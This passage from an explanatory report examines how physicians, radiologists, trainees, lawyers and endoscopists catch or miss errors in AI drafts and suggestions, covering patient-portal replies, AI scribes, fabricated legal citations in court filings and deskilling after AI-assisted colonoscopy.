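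The sample is also small. When 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 85%. More than one in five drafts was flawed, which is probably more than physicians see in a real inbox. If errors were rarer, physicians would have fewer to miss, but they would also be more likely to miss each one if Biro and colleagues are right about watchfulness.

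### Drafts in a real inbox

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. It finds that in real-world pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of the ones they used before sending them.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined audit logs of how 75 health professionals in a large New York City health system used AI drafts between October 2023 and August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, but 80% of messages received no reply, so this figure presumably excludes those messages. Use rose from 12% to 20% after refinements to the model's instructions, particularly among physicians, who preferred shorter drafts. Turnaround time fell by 6.76% (about 20 seconds, according to TechTarget's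 *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*), although staff took slightly more steps in the inbox.

A physician who ignores four drafts in five is clearly not accepting everything the software produces, but the usage figure doesn't show whether the drafts she kept were the sound ones. If she mainly rejects drafts for being long-winded, a short one with the wrong dose will get through. She presumably keeps the drafts that look right to her, which could include a reply that mistakenly blames a child's vomiting on a virus.

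To measure how often physicians catch flawed AI drafts in practice, researchers would need the patient's message, the draft, the reply that was sent, and an independent judgement of whether the draft was correct. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) draws on 146,681 sets of message, draft and final reply from three months of ordinary use at Stanford Health Care. Researchers could estimate catch rates from a collection like this if physicians who hadn't written the replies reviewed a sample and marked the flawed drafts.

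Researchers at Dartmouth have published a study with a confusingly similar number of conversations, about 146,000. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) explains that their hospital network did not let them use the models on live messages, although Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes the work as a study of a portal that uses AI to draft replies. The researchers trained models on 144,000 of the conversations and tested drafts on three sets of 300, 100 and 300 messages. In each test, they compared the AI's draft with a reply that a clinician had written without it, and a language model they had trained for the purpose estimated how much editing would turn one into the other.

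Suppose the clinician's reply has four sentences and the AI's draft has ten, and two sentences match in content. The draft then supplies half of what the clinician wanted to say (the recall), and a fifth of the draft can stay (the precision). Seegmiller and colleagues combine the two with a harmonic mean, which here gives

$$\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 + 0.2} \approx 0.29$$

They interpret this as 29% less editing. The best commercial model they tried, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt explaining what good replies contain, scored 0.26. They also had a physician and two nurses each answer the same 40 messages, and treated each person's reply as a draft for the others. The clinicians' replies scored 0.24.

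So the best AI draft was about as close to a clinician's reply as another clinician's reply would have been. The amount of editing is therefore a poor measure of error, because the physician and the nurses disagreed just as much without anyone necessarily being wrong. Dartmouth also warns that physicians may spend longer editing drafts than writing replies themselves. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing Burden* (2026) points out that the press release contains no measurements of clinicians' time.

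The content of the drafts is more useful for understanding how a reviewer might go wrong. A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she felt constantly nauseous. The AI suggested that the medicine might call for changes in diet, whereas the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Across the three test sets, small models without special prompting or training offered a medical assessment in 89% of their drafts and a treatment plan in 82%, compared with 34% and 19% of clinicians' replies. The models asked about symptoms in 2% of drafts, compared with 36% for clinicians.

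The difference in how often replies asked questions is less certain than it looks. For two of the three sets, paid clinicians wrote replies using a guide that listed questions among the things to include. Only about 5% of the replies that clinicians had actually sent to patients asked about symptoms, so busy clinicians rarely asked either. But only 38% of those replies offered an assessment, and 27% offered a plan. A draft that already contains a diagnosis and a plan looks finished, and nothing in it would remind a hurried reader to ask about pregnancy.

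### Notes on a visit the physician attended

AI scribes are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note for the medical record. The physician who checks the note was in the room, so she can compare it with what she remembers.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis. Thirty-one physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of them for errors, usually on the day of the visit. The physicians found that 18% left out something they would have included. In 11.5%, the software had made something up, and in 9.3% it had included something from the conversation that didn't belong or that it had attributed to the wrong person. Most of the errors were minor, but 19 notes (5.3%) contained one that the physician thought could cause serious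 harm if nobody corrected it, such as an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain.

That is almost exactly the error rate in the thousand-draft example, and it is probably too low. Nobody compared the notes with recordings, so the rate leaves out errors the physicians overlooked. The physicians were also looking for errors because they had been asked to as part of the pilot. Still, their results suggest that people can find omissions when they know what happened and have a reason to look.

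In the vendor's editing figures for 960 notes, physicians changed 9% of the words in the median note and left 15% of the notes unedited. Two-thirds of the notes that physicians assessed had nothing wrong with them, so the 15% left unedited are less alarming than the unedited drafts in the experiment by Biro and colleagues. Errors alone can hardly explain why one physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%.

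Interviews suggest that clinicians edit AI drafts for many reasons besides correcting errors. For *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, most of whom had used an AI scribe in more than 50 visits. Seventeen mentioned correcting inaccuracies, while 26 mentioned making the note shorter or more professional, for example by changing "black stool" to the medical term "melena". Twenty-five edited for billing or legal reasons, such as to restore a "likely" that the software had dropped from a diagnosis. A physician who changes a third of every note may therefore be particular about style but no better than her colleagues at catching a wrong dose.

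Some of the corrections took specialist knowledge. One clinician prescribed certain drugs for an overactive bladder, and the software made it look as though they were for recurrent urinary infections, for which they would have been inappropriate. A layperson comparing the note with a recording might have missed that. Anyone who had been at the appointment could have caught other errors, such as when the software recorded a spouse's organ transplant as the patient's. But clinicians can only describe errors they noticed, so the interviews can't show how many they missed.

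### Experienced readers and wrong suggestions

None of these results separates experienced physicians from inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that does. In it, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) compared radiologists with different levels of experience as they read mammograms. The radiologists were judging images with a suggested reading attached, so the experiment applies to drafts only by analogy.

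Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading what a mammogram shows. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had made it up. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

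| Radiologist's experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong more than half the time. Moderate experience made little difference, so the protection seems to have come late in their careers.

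When the suggestion was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. If suggestions were wrong once in a hundred cases and the radiologists behaved as they did here, the inexperienced group would be right 79.1% of the time and the very experienced group 81.9%. Experience would matter most when the suggestion was wrong, but those cases would be so rare that a department tracking its staff's overall accuracy with the tool on might reasonably conclude that experience no longer mattered much.

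The size of the drop is hard to interpret. Sánchez gives no figures for the same radiologists reading without suggestions, so part of the gap between the columns may come from correct suggestions helping rather than wrong ones doing harm. Nearly a third of the test suggestions were wrong, far more than in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. Sánchez treats the result as evidence that radiologists can be misled by wrong advice, but does not use the percentages to estimate what happens in a clinic.

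Two other experiments include an unaided comparison. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts marking suspicious areas. When the AI had failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and its test set contained unusually many AI errors. But the readers found many of those cancers without the AI, so their misses with it reflect automation bias rather than deskilling. Researchers have separately studied, in colonoscopy, whether months of routine AI use also reduce what physicians can do unaided.

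In the other experiment, 223 health professionals made simulated diagnoses. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, they were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than with none. The review also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, which fits the mammography results, and that people defer more when the output is harder to check.

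If medical experience protects only partly, training in how AI fails may not fully make up the difference. In a randomised trial in Sánchez's review, all 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could choose to consult a language model. Some received the model's ordinary suggestions, and others received a version with serious errors in three of the cases. The physicians who received the errors reasoned less accurately, although Sánchez does not report by how much.

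Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. The trial shows only that a medical degree and 20 hours of AI training together were not enough. A course about AI may also address the wrong habit. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a human expert. The physicians may have been deferring to advice in general, in which case knowing how language models work would not help much.

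### Knowledge, expectation and willingness to overrule

A very experienced radiologist might resist a wrong suggestion because she knows more about what cancer looks like, because she formed her own view of the image before taking in the suggestion, or because she is more willing to overrule a machine. The mammography experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and a hospital that wants to rely on its doctors' expertise needs to know which is correct.

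Physicians need the relevant knowledge to catch an error that nothing on the page reveals, such as the outdated vaccine advice. A resident who read the latest change in guidance last week will do better than a physician with thirty years in practice who missed it. Knowledge also seems to help more when the evidence is in plain view. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites an older study in which machines wrongly read electrocardiograms as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and a tenth of cases led to unnecessary drugs, including blood thinners. Biro's physicians did much worse, missing two-thirds of the errors. One possible reason is that clinicians can check a reading against the cardiogram, whereas nothing on the page points to a missing diagnosis. The two studies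 differ in so many other ways that this is only a guess.

A physician who suspects that an AI answer is wrong still needs to know a better one. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases, saw a language model's response, and then tried again. They tended to rate misleading responses as neutral or poor, which suggests they sensed a problem, but their second answers usually stayed the same or got worse. Seeing the model's reasoning didn't help. The estimates are extremely imprecise (the confidence interval for the main effect is 6 to over 5,000), but the pattern makes sense for diseases that few doctors ever see.

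The physicians who missed the ketoacidosis probably knew enough to catch it. Primary care physicians learn its signs in training, and most of them would probably have listed it if someone had asked what could be wrong with the child, but they needed to have that list in mind while reading the draft. A physician who thinks of ketoacidosis after reading only the patient's message will notice at once that the reply doesn't mention it, but may never think of it when reading the message and the draft together, because the draft already contains an answer. The breast-screening readers apparently had the same trouble when an unmarked area looked like a cleared one. The need to have possibilities in mind beforehand would also help explain why physicians can find omissions in scribes' notes, since they know from the visit what the notes should include.

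Sánchez recommends that clinicians form their own hypotheses before they consult the AI system, but presents this as a concept that nobody has directly tested.

Willingness to overrule the AI is the hardest of these to assess, because it also leads physicians to reject good advice. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, half with conventional resources alone and half with GPT-4 as well. The median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggest that some physicians dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression, although they didn't measure this. If they are right, physicians more willing to overrule GPT-4 would have scored even lower.

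Researchers could separate the three by randomly assigning physicians to see the suggestion either with the case or only after giving their own answer, which they could then change. A physician whose own answer was wrong lacked the knowledge. One who switched from a right answer to a wrong suggestion had the knowledge but trusted the software more. If physicians who answered first kept their right answers, but those who saw the suggestion with the case rarely reached the right answer, then the suggestion had kept the second group from forming an expectation. Each result would call for a different remedy. More medical training would help physicians who didn't know the answer, but it would do little for those who knew it and switched.

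### Training physicians to edit

Trainees face a more basic problem because they are still acquiring the knowledge that an experienced physician brings to a draft. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) proposes a programme for teaching them to review AI-drafted notes. Trainees have strong reasons to use AI scribes. The paper cites an evaluation at five academic health centres in which resident physicians saved 94 minutes of record-keeping for every eight hours of scheduled time, compared with an average of 13 minutes for all clinicians who adopted the software.

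A trainee who writes a note has to decide what matters in the consultation and justify her plan. Raka and colleagues worry that reading a fluent draft doesn't require her to do either. They cite the generation effect, the finding that people learn information better when they produce it than when they review it. They also say that no study has yet measured whether trainees catch errors in AI-drafted notes or whether the notes they sign are accurate. None of the 25 American medical schools with the most federal research funding had a publicly documented curriculum covering AI scribes.

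They would teach four abilities, mostly through simulated consultations. In the simplest exercise, trainees correct notes containing deliberate errors, and their teachers record what share of each type of error they catch. Trainees later receive notes in which every fact is correct but the emphasis is wrong, so that the note implies reasoning the physician never did. They have to reorganise the note and defend their changes. Periodically, they write a note from scratch without the software. They also practise deciding when to rely on the software, both in simple consultations, where it does well, and in harder ones, where several people talk at once or nobody is speaking English.

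In that last exercise, trainees also rate how confident they are that they caught the errors, then compare that rating with the number they caught. They also learn about every error they missed. This trains calibration directly, and Biro's physicians might have been less comfortable with the drafts if they had seen their scores at the end.

Raka and colleagues state that the programme is untested. Its exercises also share a limitation with most experiments in this area. A trainee who knows that the notes contain seeded errors will look for them, so she may catch a much larger share in the simulation centre than on a busy ward. Hiding seeded errors among her routine notes would measure her catch rate more accurately, but the hospital would need a way to keep them out of patients' records.

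Raka and colleagues also want trainees to learn to write notes before they learn to edit them. Early training would be mostly writing, and trainees would start using AI drafts only once they could reason through a note alone. Medical schools have no common standard for when a trainee has reached that point, and Raka and colleagues leave it as a question for research.

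## Lawyers and invented citations

Few people ever find out when a physician approves a flawed draft, but a lawyer's draft goes to a judge and to an opponent who gains by finding mistakes in it. If either finds one, the judge may explain in a public ruling how it happened. Many such rulings concern invented citations. Lawyers cite earlier court decisions, called authorities, to show what the law is, and language models sometimes cite decisions that don't exist.

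### How the citations reached the courts

The problem became widely known through Mata v. Avianca, a New York personal injury claim against an airline. As Charlotin recounts in *AI Hallucination Cases*, his public database of such rulings, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT to research their answer to the airline's motion to dismiss and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned these decisions, the claimant's lawyers filed what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith and fined them and their firm $5,000 jointly.

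The leading English ruling is the High Court's *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Ayinde wanted the council to house him while it reviewed its decision that he was not a priority. A pupil (trainee) barrister drafted and signed his grounds of claim, which cited five decisions that don't exist. The law centre that instructed her, an overstretched charity, did not check the authorities that barristers cited. The council's solicitor checked them and asked for copies. The barrister eventually drafted a reply that called the errors cosmetic, and the law centre's solicitor told a colleague to send it after changing "me" and "I" to "we".

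A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. Two judges then considered whether the barrister was in contempt of court. She denied using AI to research or draft the claim. The two judges concluded that she had either included fake cases deliberately or used AI and lied about it, but they did not decide which, so nobody has established that AI wrote the citations. They referred her and the solicitor to their regulators but did not start contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and seemed to be working beyond her competence.

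The same judges dealt with an £89.4 million claim against a Qatari bank, in which a solicitor had relied on legal research his client had done with AI tools. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and many of the real cases did not support the points made. One of the invented decisions was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge deciding the application.

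In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street firm, made the same mistake in an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy case. The opposing firm told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that didn't exist, according to Legal Cheek (2026). Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring practice, apologised to the judge by letter. Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that he admitted the firm had not properly reviewed the citations or followed its own protocols. The firm's standard review before filing also missed the errors, according to Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*.

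Another New York lawyer, defending a company in the trademark case Flycatcher v. Affable, reviewed his brief three times, but only with AI. Fourteen of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes what followed. When Judge Failla ordered him to explain himself, his response contained another false citation, and so did the next brief he tried to file. In February 2026 she ruled that, even on his own account, he had broken the rules "by submitting cases without reading them", though she did not object to lawyers using AI. She entered judgment against his client without a trial, and in October ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

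### Checking one citation

The barrister in Ayinde cited "R (on the application of El Gendi) v Camden LBC [2020] EWHC 2435 (Admin)". A reviewer can check whether the citation has the right form, whether the case exists, and whether it supports the point.

The citation is correctly formed, with a name that looks like a claim against a London borough, followed by the year, the court, a serial number and the part of the court. Correct form used to be some evidence that the writer had seen the decision, because inventing a plausible citation was almost as much work as looking one up. It no longer is, because a language model can produce a correctly formed citation to a decision that doesn't exist. Bad form is still a warning. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes a New York filing in which someone had left in a chatbot's sentence offering "a revised and more coherent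 version of the text".

A reviewer can search for El Gendi in the National Archives' free database of court decisions. There is no case of that name, but the serial number belongs to a real decision about whether a charity owed business rates. A reviewer who only confirmed that the number was real would have passed the citation, but anyone who opened the decision would have seen that it had nothing to do with homelessness. This check takes a few minutes and requires no legal training.

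Quotations can often be checked the same way. In Flycatcher, a Google search showed that a sentence the lawyer had attributed to a decision came from an article about it, as Law360 reported in *NY Judge Wants Atty To Explain Bogus AI Citations*. Lawyers still need to run these searches when they use software made for legal work. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that research tools designed to retrieve real legal sources gave false information in 17% to 33% of their answers.

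El Gendi does not exist, so nobody can read it to see whether it supports the point. The barrister later said that she had been thinking of a real decision, Kelly v Birmingham, from 2009. She had argued that section 188(3) of the Housing Act requires a council to house someone while it reviews its decision, but she acknowledged that Kelly was about section 188(1). She had also misstated the statute, since under section 188(3) the council "may" provide accommodation. A clerk can notice that the subsection numbers differ, but it takes a lawyer to decide whether a ruling on one subsection helps with a question about another, or whether a council with a choice could ever be obliged to provide accommodation.

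Errors are particularly hard to spot when a draft relies on law that has since changed. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three chatbots 60 problems in Indian contract law. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, got all 20 problems on forming a contract right, but only 7 out of 10 on when a court will order someone to carry out a contract, where Parliament had changed the law in 2018. Ten problems are too few for a reliable error rate. But if a lawyer's draft relied on a genuine decision from before the change, looking the case up would only reassure her. She would have to know that the law had changed, like the physicians who were given outdated vaccine advice.

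### Charlotin's count

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, had recorded 206 cases when NPR (2025) interviewed him that July. By 10 October 2026 he had recorded 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Charlotin includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. He makes exceptions for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He doesn't try to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

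Many of the list's 2,184 entries involve people who represented themselves, including 885 of the American ones. Lawyers appear in 587 American entries, and only 116 of those record a professional sanction, because a judge's warning is enough for an entry. The number of American entries involving lawyers grew quickly, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

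The database also can't show how well lawyers review drafts. It leaves out invented cases that lawyers delete before filing, and those that they file but nobody looks up. Nor does it record how many drafts there were, so the number of entries can rise because lawyers use AI more, even if each of them reviews as carefully as before.

A fall in cases is just as hard to interpret. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports a legal scholar's finding that the number of cases involving invented citations fell worldwide in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Lawyers may have started checking their citations, but the models may also invent fewer citations, or judges may have stopped writing about a mistake that no longer surprises them.

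The kinds of error in the rulings are probably unrepresentative too. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) summarises an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors. It classed 53% as invented cases, 20% as false quotations and 26% as real cases that the filing misrepresented. Someone with a search engine could have caught the first two kinds, which make up nearly three-quarters of the total. They are so numerous in the rulings because they are easy to catch. An opponent can find an invented case in minutes, but has to read a real one to discover that the filing misrepresented it. The true share of misrepresented cases is therefore probably higher.

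### Neglect or lost skill

Ravindran's *Is AI Creating Incompetent Experts?* presents Mata as an example of incompetence hidden by a polished document. He writes that the lawyer who used ChatGPT had 30 years' experience but couldn't identify basic citation formats in his own brief. If so, the lawyer lacked some elementary knowledge, but he is very unlikely to have lost it by delegating work to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released less than seven months before the ruling.

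The other rulings mostly show people who did not check. The law centre left the citations to the barrister, the solicitor in the bank case left them to his client, and the lawyer in Flycatcher left them to AI. Searching for a case by name takes little skill, so failing to do it is weak evidence that a lawyer has lost skill. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes Charlotin as saying that some lawyers who cite invented cases still win because they were right about the law. Some of them may just have had strong cases, but their fake citations hardly prove that they could no longer reason about the law.

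The barrister in Ayinde may well have lacked skill, not just care, since the judges thought she was out of her depth and she misread a statute. She said that nobody had checked her written work during her second six months of training, although her chambers disputed that her supervision was inadequate. If she was right, poor supervision could explain her lack of skill even if AI played no part in it.

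John and colleagues found some evidence that checking is a matter of habit. They surveyed 380 Indian law students, and those who had encountered fabricated citations several times rated how often they checked at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. Perhaps encountering fabrications made students more careful, in which case they already knew how to check. But it is at least as plausible that students who check more find more fabrications. The students also rated themselves, and the sample was not representative.

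The best place to look for lost skill is in filings that misdescribe real authorities, as Sullivan & Cromwell's motion did. The firm was careless if nobody opened those decisions, but it would be more worrying if an experienced lawyer read them and still thought they supported the motion. Even then, the lawyer might have had the skill to spot the error but deferred to the draft, as many very experienced radiologists did with wrong suggestions.

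Researchers could separate these possibilities by adding citations to briefs that refer to real decisions but don't support the points they are cited for. They would first include these briefs in lawyers' ordinary work, then give the same lawyers similar briefs with plenty of time and a warning that some of the citations were wrong. A lawyer who caught the errors only after the warning would have the skill but not be using it. If she read the decisions carefully and still missed the errors, she would lack the skill. To show that she had lost it, the researchers would also need her results on a similar test from before she started using AI.

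Lawyers who stop opening the decisions cited in a draft could still lose the skill of judging whether those decisions support a point, because they no longer practise it. Litigators have some protection, because an opponent will often read the decision and argue that it doesn't support the point. The hospital doctor lacks this feedback. A lawyer who drafts contracts may not discover a bad clause until a dispute arises years later.

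### Whether lawyers need to write to think

In an ABA Journal column, *Legal artificial intelligence is creating a hidden writing problem*, Grey argues that AI does damage beyond fake citations. She works for iManage, which sells document-management software to law firms. In her view, lawyers reach their conclusions by writing, because putting an argument into words exposes its gaps. A lawyer who edits an AI draft may fix every sentence without noticing that the argument needed a different structure. Grey thinks that junior lawyers have the most to lose and that firms could end up with nobody who can tell whether a brief is good.

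She supports this with research on how people write. Nancy Sommers, for example, found that experienced writers rethink what they are saying when they revise, while students mostly tidy the wording. This research makes it plausible that drafting helps lawyers think. But it doesn't show that lawyers who stop drafting get worse at judging drafts, or that they couldn't do the same thinking by outlining the argument before asking AI for a draft.

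Four law professors at the University of Minnesota tested a short-term version of the worry, and the result partly contradicts it. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes their randomised trial with about 100 upper-level law students. One group used Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start, and the other, according to Midwest Frontier AI, had it only for the final edit. In the first stage, students had to pull together a set of legal materials, and those with AI produced work that was 50% to 70% better, in less time. Everyone then applied the materials to a client's problem without AI. The group that had started with AI did better on this task too, though they should have done worse if they had merely copied out an analysis they didn't understand.

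This is good evidence that using AI early doesn't always leave people with a poorer grasp of the material. But a reader quoted in Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) points out that students had only 75 minutes to draft the first memo. Those without AI may have run out of time to absorb the materials, and might have understood them as well as the AI users, or better, if they'd had a day to read them. The trial also covered only one project, so it can't show what happens to a lawyer who delegates her first drafts for two years.

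In the last stage, everyone used AI to revise their memos. Weak memos often improved, while strong ones sometimes got worse. Using AI may have led good students to abandon good analysis. But luck affects any mark, so on a second marking the highest-scoring memos would tend to score slightly lower and the lowest-scoring ones higher. Nobody revised without AI, so it is unclear how much of the change the AI caused.

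An earlier trial offers some support for the concern about strong students. Schwarcz, one of the Minnesota professors, and his colleagues tested two AI tools on six legal tasks in 2025. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), the tools generally helped, but some high-performing students did worse with them. The researchers described these students as "falling asleep at the wheel", which is also the most likely reason the experienced recruiters did worse with the better hiring software.

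How the tool presents its help may also matter. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a tool for reviewing debt claims that the debtor hasn't answered. The tool highlights and cites the relevant passages, and people using it were faster and more accurate. The paper also describes an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students read legal complaints. Highlighting saved them 30% of their time with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Because highlights send readers back to the source, they may also keep them more practised at reading it. Neither experiment tested this, since both measured how people performed with help.

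### What a duty to verify can do

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) gives lawyers advice on generative AI. As Vaquill quotes it, managers "must establish clear policies" on the use of generative AI, and how much a lawyer should verify depends on the tool and the task. This is sensible, since corrected punctuation doesn't need to be checked against the law reports. But the lawyer has to know how often the tool gets that task wrong, and people who trust a tool too much will verify too little while believing they are complying.

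Later rules leave less to her discretion. In Ayinde, the High Court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before using it, even if someone else did the research. It also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to ensure lawyers comply. The UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to one American state's court rules, under which filings must verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Failla relied on an older and more demanding rule from the federal appeals court above her, requiring lawyers to read the authorities they cite.

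A duty to confirm that cited cases exist would do less for a lawyer's judgement than a duty to read them. She could confirm that 60 cases exist by asking an assistant to look them up, and learn nothing about the law. Reading them would at least give her regular practice in deciding what a decision supports, although a rule can't make her read attentively.

Much of what courts do after a failure is assign blame. In November 2026, Keckley reported in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* that a Delaware judge had found three lawyers in breach of their duties over one brief but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility anyway. In another case, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more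 forthcoming. Courts have good reasons to reward honesty, but a lawyer's candour after the event is little evidence of whether she can recognise a bad argument.

Knowing about the duty doesn't reliably make people check, either. Sullivan & Cromwell had protocols, and 81.6% of the Indian students knew that submitting invented cases could put them in contempt of court, although 71.1% had received no formal training in using AI ethically. The judges in Ayinde concluded that publishing guidance was not enough. The threat of punishment did lead the law centre's solicitor to tell his colleagues to check every citation that a barrister gives them. That should stop another invented case like El Gendi, but to catch a citation like Kelly, someone at the centre would have to read the decision and know enough housing law to see that it answers a different question.

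## Endoscopists and accountants: skill measured after the tool is removed

Court rulings can't show whether lawyers have lost skill, because nobody tested the lawyers before they started using AI. Colonoscopy comes closer to such a test because endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, routinely record what they find. Researchers can therefore compare their unassisted results from before and after an AI tool arrived. The tool analyses the video during the examination and marks anything that looks like a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall), and the doctor decides whether the mark is right. Because the tool doesn't write anything, this evidence, like the mammography experiments, applies to drafting only by analogy. It is still useful because researchers measured what doctors could do without the tool after they had got used to it.

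### Nineteen Polish endoscopists

The usual measure of an endoscopist's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a polyp that can turn into cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined this rate at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial in which AI use depended on the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

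The researchers compared colonoscopies from about three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after, on days when the AI was off. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI arrived, when the doctors were still getting used to it. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

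Before they began using AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4%. In colonoscopies they did without AI afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4%. This is a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

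Many people heard about this as a drop of a fifth. Reiss, for example, reports a drop of roughly 20% in the ability to detect adenomas in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. The rate fell by six percentage points from 28.4%, which is a relative drop of about 21%. But it counts colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, not the number of adenomas found, so the drop doesn't mean that doctors found 20% fewer tumours. Adenomas are also not yet cancers. The doctors found cancer in 6 of the 795 earlier patients and 8 of the 648 later ones, much too few cases to show a change in either direction.

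The detection rate is also not a catch rate, because nobody knows how many of the patients had adenomas. A lower detection rate could mean that the endoscopists missed more adenomas or that there were fewer to find. The number of correct flags in the thousand-draft example was ambiguous in a similar way, since it fell by the same amount when the doctor got worse as when the software improved.

### Different patients, or different doctors

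The later patients were younger than the earlier ones (median age 59 instead of 62), which would tend to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men (45% instead of 38%), which would tend to raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the odds ratio. But the researchers could adjust only for what the centres had recorded, and the reason for the colonoscopy was missing for more than a third of patients.

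One reason to suspect unrecorded differences is that Poland suspended its national bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed appointments for patients on the centres' waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies in the comparison rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Patients who had been waiting may have had fewer adenomas than those the centres had seen sooner. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this kind of difference a major concern and notes that it is unclear whether the trial had randomly assigned all the later patients examined without AI.

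The results from days when the doctors used AI fit two explanations. With AI, they found an adenoma in 25.3% of 734 colonoscopies, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier, although the difference could be chance. Detection was thus lower than before on days with and without AI, but somewhat better with it. This could have happened because the later patients had fewer adenomas. It could also have happened because the doctors had become worse without AI and the AI made up part of the loss, which is how Budzyń and colleagues interpret it. They also suggest that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI, because the doctors in the comparison groups had been using it on other days. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking, trial by trial, whether those doctors had used AI.

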